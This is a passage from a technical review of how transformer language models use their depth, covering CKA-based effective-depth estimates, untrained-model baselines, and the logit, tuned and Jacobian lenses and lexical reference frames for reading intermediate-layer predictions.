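Fifteen of the models fall below the idealised value for their depth, and the gap depends more on model family than on parameter count. The gap is 32 to 44 per cent in five Qwen3.5 models, 40 to 41 per cent in three OLMo 2 models and 23 to 28 per cent in five models of the older Pythia family. Mistral 7B, at 21 per cent, is close to Llama. Only Gemma 3 12B is above the idealised value, by 18 per cent.

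These gaps are more informative than the ratio $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$, which falls with depth even in the idealised stack. From the smallest Qwen3.5 model to the largest, the ratio drops from 0.045 to 0.021, while $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ rises from 1.08 to 1.34. Models in this family with lower ratios tend to score higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation −0.90). But the larger models are also deeper, and Gahtan and colleagues don't treat the ratio as a measure of ability.

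The choice of text also matters. Resampling the passages barely changes Llama's ratio (0.0459 to 0.0462), but a separate check on Wikipedia articles gave 0.035, which corresponds to a $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of 1.12 and a gap of about 42 per cent. The difference in Llama's ratio between web text and Wikipedia is as large as the difference between Llama and OLMo 2 on the web text.

### What makes the states so similar

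The gap could have arisen because real updates differ in size, or because the embedding persists through every layer. Gahtan and colleagues recalculated the expected value for each model using its measured update sizes, then added its embedding. The actual values for all sixteen models were still 17 to 77 per cent below the expected ones. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the expected value fell below the actual one in every model. Correlated updates therefore more than account for the gap.

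When the updates were compared directly in six models, the average CKA between those of neighbouring layers was between 0.60 and 0.85. This seems to conflict with *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026), which measured the angle between neighbouring updates for individual tokens and found only weak correlations.

The two results are compatible because CKA ignores the direction in which a layer writes. If one layer records the language of the four texts in the first entry of the stream and the next layer records it in the second, the two updates are at right angles for every text, but their CKA is 1 because both separate the English texts from the French ones. Liu and colleagues also used single tokens rather than averages over whole passages, which could contribute to the difference.

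### Very large vectors at the first position

Gemma's exceptional value results mostly from how the measurement handles the first token. In many language models, the stream vector at the first position becomes far longer than those at other positions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces this to one or two early sublayers that write extreme values into a few entries of the stream. The values persist because the intermediate layers add comparatively little to those entries, and late sublayers then cancel them with values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of layer 2 adds the extreme values and the MLP of layer 31 removes them.

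Such a vector dominates any calculation that weights tokens by length. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower limit for this effect within a single text. If the first vector has squared length $M$ and the squared lengths of the others add up to $R$, at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length lies along one direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first vector is up to 310 times as long as the others. At that ratio, with 511 other vectors of length 1, the limit is about 99.5 per cent. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first layer's MLP in Llama 3 8B from writing to the first token, the extreme vector didn't appear, and the states remained spread over more directions.

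$D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ compares different texts rather than the tokens of one text, but the problem still affects it because it averages over tokens. Llama's tokeniser puts the same marker at the start of every text. Nothing comes before the marker, so its vector is identical in all of them. A vector 310 times the ordinary length contributes 0.6 of an ordinary length to an average over 512 tokens, but 3.1 ordinary lengths to an average over 100 tokens. Two passages can therefore have different states just because one is longer.

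Gahtan and colleagues tested several corrections:

| Correction | Gap, Gemma 3 12B | Gap, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17% | 24% |
| Use only the second token | 42% | 41% |
| Bring every token's vector to the same length before averaging | 34% | 41% |
| Remove the direction in which the texts vary most | 31% | 39% |
| Remove the three such directions | 27% | 35% |

All sixteen models fall below the idealised value when lengths are equalised or the single leading direction is removed. Equalising lengths seems the better correction. The second token has almost no context, so its state is little evidence of how a model processes a passage. Removing leading directions also removes much of what CKA measures. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in Llama 2 7B Chat, the pattern of CKA between nearby layers closely followed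 the top three directions of variation.

Gemma's architecture alone doesn't produce the exceptional value. An untrained Gemma 3 4B has a gap of 44 per cent, against 2 per cent in the trained model. Gemma normalises the vectors that attention uses to match tokens, and switching off this normalisation in the trained 4B model raised its value to 60 per cent above the idealised one. The normalisation therefore seems to reduce the distortion rather than cause it.

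### Untrained models and the effect of training

The $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of a model with random weights shows how much similarity the architecture creates without learning. Gahtan and colleagues compared nine trained models with untrained versions, and the largest difference in $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ was 0.018. They conclude that architecture and initialisation largely determine the order of magnitude.

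But 0.018 is not small compared with ratios of 0.02 to 0.07. Multiplying the ratios by the number of layers shows what training changed:

| Model | Layers | Idealised stack | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 16 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.11 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 1.95 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.39 | 1.34 |

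Llama and the smaller Qwen model have the same depth, but training made Llama's states more distinct and Qwen's more alike. The untrained models are also well below the idealised value, so the gap isn't a sign that the layers have learned to repeat one another. The untrained models probably fall short because even a random layer tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Its update then separates the texts in much the same way as its input does, and CKA counts this as correlation even though the layers' weights are independent.

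Model families also differ in how the gap changes during training. OLMo 2 1B had a gap of about 40 per cent at its first available checkpoint after initialisation, at 21 billion tokens, and the gap in OLMo 2 13B stayed between 40 and 43 per cent from initialisation to 5 trillion tokens. In Pythia 1.4B the gap shrank from 44 per cent at 2 billion tokens to 26 per cent at 300 billion, so its states became steadily more distinct.

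To test whether the bypass causes the similarity, the researchers trained a small 12-layer model on Shakespeare's text, letter by letter. They multiplied the stream by a factor $\gamma$ before each sublayer added its output. This happens twice per layer, so a $\gamma$ of 0.5 preserves a quarter of the stream from one layer to the next.

| $\gamma$ | $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ | $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ | Final loss on unseen text |
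|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 | 1.13 | 3.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.092 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.124 | 1.49 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.268 | 3.22 | 3.35 |

A model can reach a loss of 3.35 from letter frequencies alone, so the two models with the most distinct states had learned almost nothing. The ordinary model had reached 1.56 before it began to memorise its training text. The experiment supports the idea that the bypass keeps the states similar, but also shows that a higher $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ isn't necessarily an improvement. It covers only one tiny model, with two or three training runs per setting.

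### Why a value near 1.5 doesn't mean that two layers are enough

The idealised stack is the clearest counterexample. It has 32 layers and a $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of 1.94, but each layer contributes an equal and unrelated part of the final state. Keeping only the first two layers would produce a state whose similarity to the final state is 2/32, or 0.06.

Real models also benefit from depth when most of their layers behave alike. In Pythia 410M, Liu and colleagues found that most of the middle layers turn the stream by similarly small angles for 99.6 per cent of tokens. They then fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a family that DeepMind trained at many sizes, with separate terms for width, depth and training data. The depth term of the loss was inversely proportional to depth raised to the power 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves it. They suggest that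 similar layers make partly independent errors, which average out, and they consider this averaging an inefficient use of depth.

For the same reason, $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is a poor guide to which layers to prune. Gahtan and colleagues ranked layers by how much $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ changed without them, and compared this ranking with one based on Block Influence, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the stream before and after a layer. Skipping four layers of Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity from 4.6 to 10.0 with the Block Influence ranking, and to 34,625 with the $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ ranking. A layer's state includes everything that earlier layers have written, so its similarity to other states is weak evidence about the one update that skipping the layer removes.

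CKA can also miss changes that matter to the output. If a layer reversed the sign of every entry in the stream, its CKA with the previous layer would be 1. But the output matrix would stay the same, so every logit would change sign and the least likely token would become the most likely. CKA ignores rotations, which makes sense when comparing two separately trained networks, because they may store the same information in different directions. This is harder to justify within one model, where all layers write to the same stream and the output matrix reads particular directions of it.

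Small components also have little effect on CKA. Suppose two layers record the language of the four texts with a strength of 10, and each also records one other property with a strength of 1. Even if the two weaker properties are unrelated, the layers' CKA is 0.9999. A late correction that determines the next token could easily be this small.

### Computing the baseline first

Comparing trained models with untrained ones is useful for other measures too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this comparison to sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal states into candidate features. Standard scores for how well a written explanation matches each feature were often similar for trained and random models. Another measure did separate them, since features became less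 tied to individual tokens with depth only in the trained models. Similar scores on one measure therefore don't imply that training made no difference, because the measure may fail to detect it.

Anyone estimating effective depth should run the same procedure on an untrained or idealised stack before interpreting the result. If the untrained model gets nearly the same value, the estimate mostly describes the architecture. The choice of untrained model also matters. Heap and colleagues tested both the original starting weights and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the new random weights generally gave results closer to the trained model's. Depth estimates would benefit from separating the effect of larger weights from the effect of what the weights have learned.

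The baseline also has to use the same number of texts, because CKA is above zero even for unrelated random states. According to a formula that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite, the chance value for states with $d$ entries and $n$ texts is about

$$\frac{d}{d + n + 1}$$

With 1,024 entries and 10,000 texts, the chance value is 0.093, which matches what Gahtan and colleagues measured for random states. As a result, 32 unrelated layers have a $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of about 8.2 instead of 32. With only 1,000 texts, the chance value would be 0.51 and $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ would be 1.92, so unrelated layers would look slightly more alike than those of the idealised stack. A corrected version of CKA removes this bias. In the seven real models that Gahtan and colleagues checked, the correction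 changed $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ by no more than 0.002.

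## Choosing how to read a prediction from an intermediate layer

The depth at which a prediction becomes readable depends on the lens used to read it. The stream after $l$ layers differs from the final one by the updates still to come:

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} (a_k + m_k)$$

Every lens replaces the sum of the remaining layers' updates with something else. The logit lens uses zero, the tuned lens uses a trained correction, and the Jacobian lens uses the average linear effect of those layers. Lexical reference frames, the newest method, run the remaining layers with restricted attention. The choice of lens can change the estimate of effective depth by more than three quarters of a model's depth.

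### The logit lens

With $W_U$ as the output matrix, the logit lens is

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

An answer is readable at layer $l$ if the model would produce it by stopping at that layer and applying its ordinary output step. This method, called the logit lens, needs no additional training, so any answer it produces must come from the model.

The logit lens can fail because intermediate layers don't have to store information in the form that the output matrix uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for several open models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a possible continuation. nostalgebraist tried to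 fix the lens for GPT-Neo by running the model's last layer before the output step, but this helped only partly.

Shared weights can produce the same symptom. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied SmolLM3-3B, which uses one matrix for both input and output, and OLMo3-7B, which uses separate ones. The logit lens, applied to the embedding, returned the input token at most positions in SmolLM3 but almost never in OLMo3.

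The logit lens also favours some tokens over others. Belrose et al. averaged its predictions over many positions in GPT-Neo 2.7B and compared them with the averaged final predictions. For most layers the KL divergence was 4 to 5 bits. The same comparison between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B gave 0.0068 bits. If the lens gives a token too little probability, that token will seem to become readable late, regardless of what the model is computing.

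This misalignment can grow during training. Gu and colleagues measured how often the logit lens agreed with the model's top token, averaged over layers. Between the first trained checkpoint they examined and the finished model, agreement fell from 21 to 4 per cent in SmolLM3 and from 27 to 15 per cent in OLMo3. Part of this drop comes from the lens fitting less well, so the logit lens alone would overstate any increase in the number of layers the models need.

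### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues add a trained matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector can supply the average of the missing updates, and the matrix can move information into directions that the output matrix uses. Training minimises the average divergence from the model's final distribution $p$:

$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l))\right]$$

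The lens is trained to match the model's own output distribution rather than the true next token, so it isn't rewarded for learning more about the text than the model has. Belrose et al. fitted a full set of lenses in under an hour on eight GPUs.

With the tuned lens, an answer is readable at layer $l$ if one affine map, the same for every text, can turn the residual stream at that layer into the answer. Suppose the stream has two numbers and the output matrix uses only the first. Layer 6 writes the answer into the second number, and layer 9 copies it into the first. The logit lens shows the answer only after layer 9, but a tuned lens can show it after layer 6 because its matrix can do the same copying.

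A trained lens might rely on information that the model doesn't use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream after layer 18 of Pythia 410M that most influenced the lens's output, then erased each one in the model. A direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction influenced the lens's output without also influencing the model's. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along a lens's ten most influential directions with values from another text. At every layer, the lens's prediction and the model's changed in more similar ways with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

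### How much the two lenses disagree

In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the two lenses give similar depth profiles. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, measured how often each lens's top token was the word that actually came next in Wikipedia text:

| Read after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1st layer | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 4th layer | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 7th layer | 10.8% | 19.0% |
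| 8th layer | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 9th layer | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 11th layer | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 12th layer | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The finished model is right 39 per cent of the time. The tuned lens first reaches half of that accuracy after the eighth layer and the logit lens after the ninth, so the choice of lens changes this estimate by one layer out of twelve. The table reports accuracy on the text, not how often each lens agrees with the model's own output.

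The disagreement between the logit lens and the tuned lens is more serious when researchers use them to rank individual examples. For each example, Belrose and colleagues measured how many layers Pythia 12B took to settle on its top answer, and compared this with how late in training it had settled on that answer. The two measures correlated positively on all 11 tasks with the tuned lens, but not on all of them with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight tasks. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

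Some comparisons hold with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested five Pythia models on copying a token from earlier in a sequence. In all five, predictions of rare tokens came close to their final form at a later layer than predictions of very frequent ones. In Pythia 1.4B, the delay was 28 per cent of the model's depth with the logit lens and 21 per cent with the tuned lens. In Pythia 1B, the tuned lens gave the longer delay, at 14 per cent compared with 11 per cent for the logit lens. The tuned lenses had been fitted on random token sequences, which may have made them less accurate on the copying task.

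The study extracted the connections that the model appeared to use for copying tokens in each frequency band. It found that connections specific to one band helped the other bands almost as much, so the delay isn't evidence that rare tokens need a different computation.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens, which had little effect on its results. That check was exploratory and used one training run per lens, a sparse selection of layers and 100 yes-or-no prompts. Agreement between lenses has to be checked for each model and task.

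### What the first layers seem to predict

The lenses disagree most about early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) grouped top readings by how common each token is in Wikipedia. With the tuned lens, more than 75 per cent of the readings after the first layer of Pythia 6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, most readings in the early layers were outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues trust the tuned lens and conclude that early layers produce statistical guesses, which later layers refine.

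The guesses might instead come from the lens. KL divergence gives frequent tokens more influence on training, so the lens might have learned to read only those. Gupta and colleagues first checked whether the tuned lens assigned too much probability to common tokens, and found that its average probabilities matched those of the model's final output. This is weak evidence against the lens being the source, because a lens that ignored the residual stream and always returned the average final distribution would also match, even though its top token would always be a common one.

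In a second, stronger check, they retrained the lens after reducing the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000. In Pythia 6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top reading in early layers. Its weight in training therefore doesn't explain its dominance, though the test changed only this token's weight.

They also argue that a bias in the lens would appear at every layer, since each layer's lens is trained with the same objective. But a lens would need to default to common words only where the residual stream has too little information for a better prediction, which is most likely in the early layers. The results therefore don't establish whether the early guesses are represented in the model or produced by the lens.

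In either case, some early agreement with the final prediction is coincidental. "The" makes up 4 to 5 per cent of tokens in the word counts of Gupta et al., so a lens that always predicted "the" would match the final prediction about that often. The tuned lens matches it 3.5 per cent of the time at GPT-2's embedding, which is no better, and 9.0 per cent of the time after the first layer, which is only a little better. A lens that always predicts the same word is a useful baseline for any claim that a prediction is readable early.

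In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues tested the tuned lens without relying on its readings. They used activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another. While a model answered a multiple-choice question with the options A to D, they inserted the state from a run on a sentiment question (answered "positive" or "negative"). The model still chose a letter if they replaced the state at an early layer, but gave a sentiment if they replaced it at a late one. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, this change happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above other tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the tuned lens showed the change too late, because near-misses such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter stayed among the top tokens.

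### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here it records how a small change to the stream at layer $l$ and position $t$ would change the final stream at position $t'$. The lens averages this matrix over many prompts and over the current and all later positions:

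$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompts}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

It then applies the usual output step to the transformed stream:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l))$$

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the lens's matrix, $J_l$, comes from the model's derivatives and not from fitting the lens to the model's predictions. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix.

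With the Jacobian lens, a token is readable at layer $l$ if the residual stream there tends, across contexts, to promote that token now or later. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gurnee et al. interpret the lens's top tokens as those the model is poised to put into words. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading these tokens as next-token predictions. When a model is working out a two-step answer, the lens might rank the intermediate fact first even though the model is not about to say it.

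The lens therefore gives little information about when the next token is settled. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) counted how many consecutive layers, ending with the last, had the true next token as the lens's top token. The average for Qwen3-8B on six tasks was 0.94 layers. Positions where the model was wrong presumably lower this average. Restricting the lens to the current position raised the average only to 1.00, so including later positions isn't the main reason it is low.

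Yan and colleagues also explain why the lens works poorly in early layers. $J_l$ would be the slope of the best linear prediction of the average final stream if the streams were normally distributed, but they aren't, and the remaining layers aren't linear. On Qwen3-8B, both problems caused larger errors in layers further from the output. The formula also has no constant term, so it leaves out any update that the remaining layers make regardless of their input.

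Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens works best after the first third of the model and before the final layers. *U-Space* (2026) applies this finding by reading every model at two thirds of its depth. That is a sensible way to look for intermediate concepts, but it fixes the depth in advance and so can't estimate it.

### Lexical reference frames

LexFrame (lexical reference frames), from Gu and colleagues, runs the residual stream through the model's own remaining layers but limits how many times information can move between positions. In LexFrame[n], n is that limit.

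LexFrame[0] takes the stream at one position and passes it through the normalisation and feed-forward parts of each remaining layer. It replaces the output of attention with a typical value,

$$\hat{a}_k(y) = \bar{a}_k + G_k(y - \bar{y}_k)$$

where $y$ is the input to attention in layer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ and $\bar{a}_k$ are the average input and output. The matrix $G_k$ is a linear estimate of how the output varies with the input, fitted on ordinary text. An answer is readable at layer $l$ if the remaining layers can produce it from this position's stream, with nothing more from the rest of the prompt.

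LexFrame[1] restores the real attention from this position to the earlier ones in every remaining layer. The earlier positions still pass through those layers under the rules of LexFrame[0], so they can't exchange any more information with each other. LexFrame[2] allows them one such exchange, and each higher order allows one more. With no limit on the order, the method gives the same result as running the full model.

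Gu and colleagues compared these frames with two lenses on SmolLM3-3B (36 layers) and OLMo3-7B (32 layers). The table gives the average divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ of each reading $q$ from the model's output $p$. It also gives the share of layers in the unbroken run, ending at the last layer, where the reading's top token matched the model's.

| Method | Divergence, SmolLM3 | Divergence, OLMo3 | Share of layers in agreement, SmolLM3 | Share of layers in agreement, OLMo3 |
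|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 29.06 nats | 5.66 nats | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Jacobian lens | 7.51 nats | 6.19 nats | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| LexFrame[0] | 0.87 nats | 0.93 nats | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| LexFrame[1] | 0.16 nats | 0.15 nats | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LexFrame[2] | 0.06 nats | 0.05 nats | 0.89 | 0.90 |

In SmolLM3, readings from LexFrame[1] match the final answer over about the last 30 layers, while readings from the logit lens match it over about the last one. If effective depth were defined as the layer where this match begins, the ratio would be about 0.18 with LexFrame[1] and 0.97 with the logit lens. Gu et al. left out the tuned lens because it is trained to match the same output they use to score the readings, so the table doesn't show how it would compare.

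In one of their examples, OLMo3's top prediction for the next token after "A review of Boulter's performance in The" is "Guardian" (probability 0.29), followed by "Times" (0.22). In readings taken after every fourth layer, "Guardian" ranks first from layer 16 onward with LexFrame[1], from layer 20 with the Jacobian lens and from layer 24 with the logit lens. At layer 12, LexFrame[1] gives "Times", a plausible newspaper but not the model's final prediction.

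LexFrame also predicts the effects of interventions better than the lenses do. When Gu and colleagues removed one layer's update at one position, the change in the LexFrame[1] reading correlated with the actual effect on the predicted token's logit at 0.88 in SmolLM3 and 0.90 in OLMo3. The correlations for the logit lens were 0.08 and 0.14. The logit lens would therefore have been nearly useless for deciding how much each layer contributed to a prediction in these models.

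LexFrame isn't an independent check on the model, because both run most of the same computation. Even in an OLMo3 with random weights, the LexFrame[1] reading diverged from the output by only 0.11 nats. In SmolLM3, replacing attention with a fixed average instead of the linear estimate raised LexFrame[1]'s divergence from 0.16 to 1.26 nats. Lengthening the texts from 128 to 1,024 tokens raised it from 0.16 to 0.25 nats, since a longer text leaves more attention for the method to omit.

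### A limit on lenses with fixed directions

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses each apply the same map to every text at a given layer. The remaining layers' computation depends on the context, and Gu and colleagues derived a limit on how closely a fixed map can approximate it.

For a given token, the gradient of its logit (measured relative to the average logit) is the direction in which a small change to the stream raises that logit fastest. Let $\hat{b}_1, \dots, \hat{b}_m$ be these directions in $m$ contexts, each scaled to length 1, and let $\bar{b}$ be their average. A lens offers one fixed direction $r$ of length 1. Its average cosine with the true directions is

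$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r \cdot \hat{b}_i = r \cdot \bar{b} \;\le\; \|\bar{b}\|$$

If the directions in two contexts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best fixed direction is the diagonal between them, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. As the number of contexts grows, the highest average cosine a fixed direction can have with them approaches $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average cosine between the directions in different contexts.

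Halfway through the model, a single direction can reach a cosine of at most 0.30 with the true directions in SmolLM3 and 0.35 in OLMo3. The OLMo3 limit corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees. After layer 16 of OLMo3, the logit lens is 75 degrees from the true directions and the Jacobian lens is 77 degrees from them, so neither could improve much while using a single direction. LexFrame[1], whose directions change with the context, reaches a cosine of 0.97 in both models.

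The limit also applies to the tuned lens, but it doesn't restrict how accurate a lens's predictions can be. A gradient describes how the logit would respond to a small change, and a lens can give the right top token without matching that response. Even the exact gradient is a poor guide to the logit's value, since its product with the stream correlated with the logit at only 0.10 in SmolLM3 and 0.02 in OLMo3. The limit is a reason to be cautious about using lens directions to explain or alter a prediction, but a much weaker reason to reject the depth at which a lens first shows the answer.

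### Information present and computation finished

The more of the remaining computation a method performs, the earlier it tends to show the answer. A method that runs every remaining layer with full attention shows it at layer 0, when the model has only looked up the embeddings. Being able to read the answer early is therefore evidence that the information is present, but not that the later layers are unnecessary. LexFrame[1] matches the top token at the embedding for 42 per cent of positions in SmolLM3 and 39 per cent in OLMo3, but it uses every layer of the model to do so.

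The invented ten-layer model described earlier needs only five of its layers, but none of these three methods gives that count. The logit lens shows Canberra only after layer 10. LexFrame[0] shows it at layer 0, because LexFrame[0] runs all ten layers and this model has no attention to restrict. A tuned lens trained only on texts that receive the same updates would also show Canberra at layer 0, since its vector $b_0$ could contain the sum of those updates, (8, −0.2).

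A tuned lens does less of the later layers' computation than LexFrame, but the same objection applies to it. If its matrix makes an answer readable at layer 6, the layers above may still have to perform an equivalent transformation before the model can use the answer. An engineer who stops the model at layer 6 must keep the lens's matrix as part of the model. Stopping there with LexFrame saves no computation, because reading the answer requires running the later layers.

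The logit lens can make the opposite error and show an answer later than the model computes it. If the answer doesn't appear at layer 6, the model may already have computed it but stored it in directions that the output matrix doesn't use. The later layers might then only be converting it to directions that the matrix uses. In that case, the tuned lens would show the answer earlier than the logit lens. But the tuned lens could also show it earlier by combining information that the model hasn't yet put together.

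Comparing different orders of LexFrame gives more specific information than any single reading. In SmolLM3, the share of layers in agreement rises from 0.58 to 0.82 when a position can attend to earlier positions, and to 0.89 when those earlier positions can also exchange information once. From the layer where LexFrame[1] settles, a linear estimate can replace the remaining attention among earlier positions without changing the top token. This result covers only that attention, so the feed-forward layers may all still be necessary.

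### Which lens to use

The logit lens is the right choice for showing what an unmodified model would produce if it stopped early, even where its readings are poor, because those are the predictions a user would get. The tuned lens is better for testing whether a simple map can recover the answer from the residual stream. Papers that use it should also report which text the lens was trained on and the score of a lens that ignores the stream.

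The Jacobian lens is useful for finding concepts that the model may express later, but it is poorly suited to estimating when the next token is settled. LexFrame is useful for studying how much a prediction still depends on exchanges between positions, but it takes the most computation to apply of the four methods. Reading every layer of OLMo3 with LexFrame[1] takes about as much computation as 33 ordinary forward passes, whereas the other three methods need only a matrix multiplication or two per state after any fitting. Fitting the Jacobian lens is slow, however. It took Gu and colleagues 18 times as long as all their LexFrame readings in one model and 44 times as long in the other.

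In comparisons between models or checkpoints, a change in the lens's accuracy can look like a change in depth. Refitting the tuned lens for each model reduces this risk, though reusing one can be acceptable for closely related models. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, and found that this lens did not perform significantly worse on conversations than one trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, the divergence from the model's output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

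## Deciding when an early prediction counts as settled

A lens gives a prediction after every layer, but researchers must decide when that prediction is close enough to the final one to count as settled. They choose how to measure the distance between the two predictions, what threshold the distance has to meet, whether it may rise above the threshold again in a later layer, and whether to average over tokens before or after applying the threshold. For the same model and lens, these choices can move the estimated settling point from the first few layers to the last few.

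### One token with five possible depths

Suppose that a lens gives these distances from the final prediction for one token in an invented ten-layer model:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |

If $D_l$ is the distance after layer $l$ and $g$ is the threshold, the two common rules are

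$$\text{first crossing} = \min\{l : D_l \le g\}$$

$$\text{last crossing} = \min\{l : D_k \le g \text{ for every } k \ge l\}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the reading comes close enough at layer 3, moves away again at layers 4 and 5, and stays close from layer 6. Other thresholds give other depths:

| Threshold | First crossing | Last crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Half of the maximum (0.475) | 3 | 7 |
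| 0.25 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |

The effective depth ratio for this token can therefore be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. A small change in the threshold can also have a large effect. Lowering it from 0.45 to 0.44 moves the first crossing from layer 3 to layer 7.

First crossing is the better rule for finding when the stream first supports a reading like the final one, and last crossing is better for finding the layer from which every reading meets the threshold. An engineer who relied on the first crossing and stopped this model after layer 4 would get a prediction that misses the threshold.

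One bad reading near the output can move the last crossing to a later layer. If the distance after layer 9 were 0.55 instead of 0.04, the last crossing at a threshold of 0.5 would move from layer 6 to layer 10, even if the high reading were only a lens error. A compromise is to require several readings in a row within the threshold. With three in a row, this token would settle at layer 6 in both cases.

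Gupta and colleagues mainly report the first crossing, and found similar patterns when they repeated their analysis with the last crossing. Gu and colleagues use the last crossing, counting the unbroken run of matching layers back from the output. Hu likewise describes the settling layer as the one beyond which the reading stops changing.

Neither rule can be used to stop a model early, because both compare each reading with a final prediction that the model hasn't yet made. Gu and colleagues also tried a rule that avoids this problem by stopping once the top token's probability is high enough. With the cut-off set for 95 per cent agreement with the model, LexFrame[1] would skip only 45 per cent of the layers of SmolLM3-3B, although its readings match the model's top token over 82 per cent of them.

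### Choosing a distance

The simplest test of closeness is a top-1 match, in which the reading and the final prediction have the same most probable token. It is easy to interpret, but unstable when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the model finally gives "tea" a probability of 0.41 and "coffee" 0.40, and one layer earlier the two values were swapped. The prediction settles only at the last layer by top-1 match, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is less than 0.0001 bits, so almost any threshold on it would accept the earlier reading.

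As the earlier example of Sydney and Canberra showed, a divergence threshold can accept a reading that favours the wrong token. If the model is finally certain of one token, and a reading gives that token a probability of $q$, their Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1+q)\log_2(1+q) - q\log_2 q\right]$$

If the final prediction is certain, the divergence is at most 0.5 bits whenever the early prediction gives the final token a probability of at least 29 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, an early prediction of 30 per cent Canberra and 70 per cent Sydney therefore counts as settled when the final answer is Canberra. A threshold of 0.25 bits requires at least 58 per cent, which guarantees that the top tokens match, while a threshold of 0.75 bits requires only about 10 per cent.

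The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a reading gives Canberra only 5 per cent and every other token less, the top tokens match, but the divergence is 0.85 bits.

Rank is a more flexible criterion than top-1 match. Gupta and colleagues take the model's final predicted token and find the first layer at which it is among the top k tokens of the early prediction, where k can be 1, 10 or another number. This shows how the token moves up the ranking but not how probable it is, since a token in second place might have a probability of 45 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

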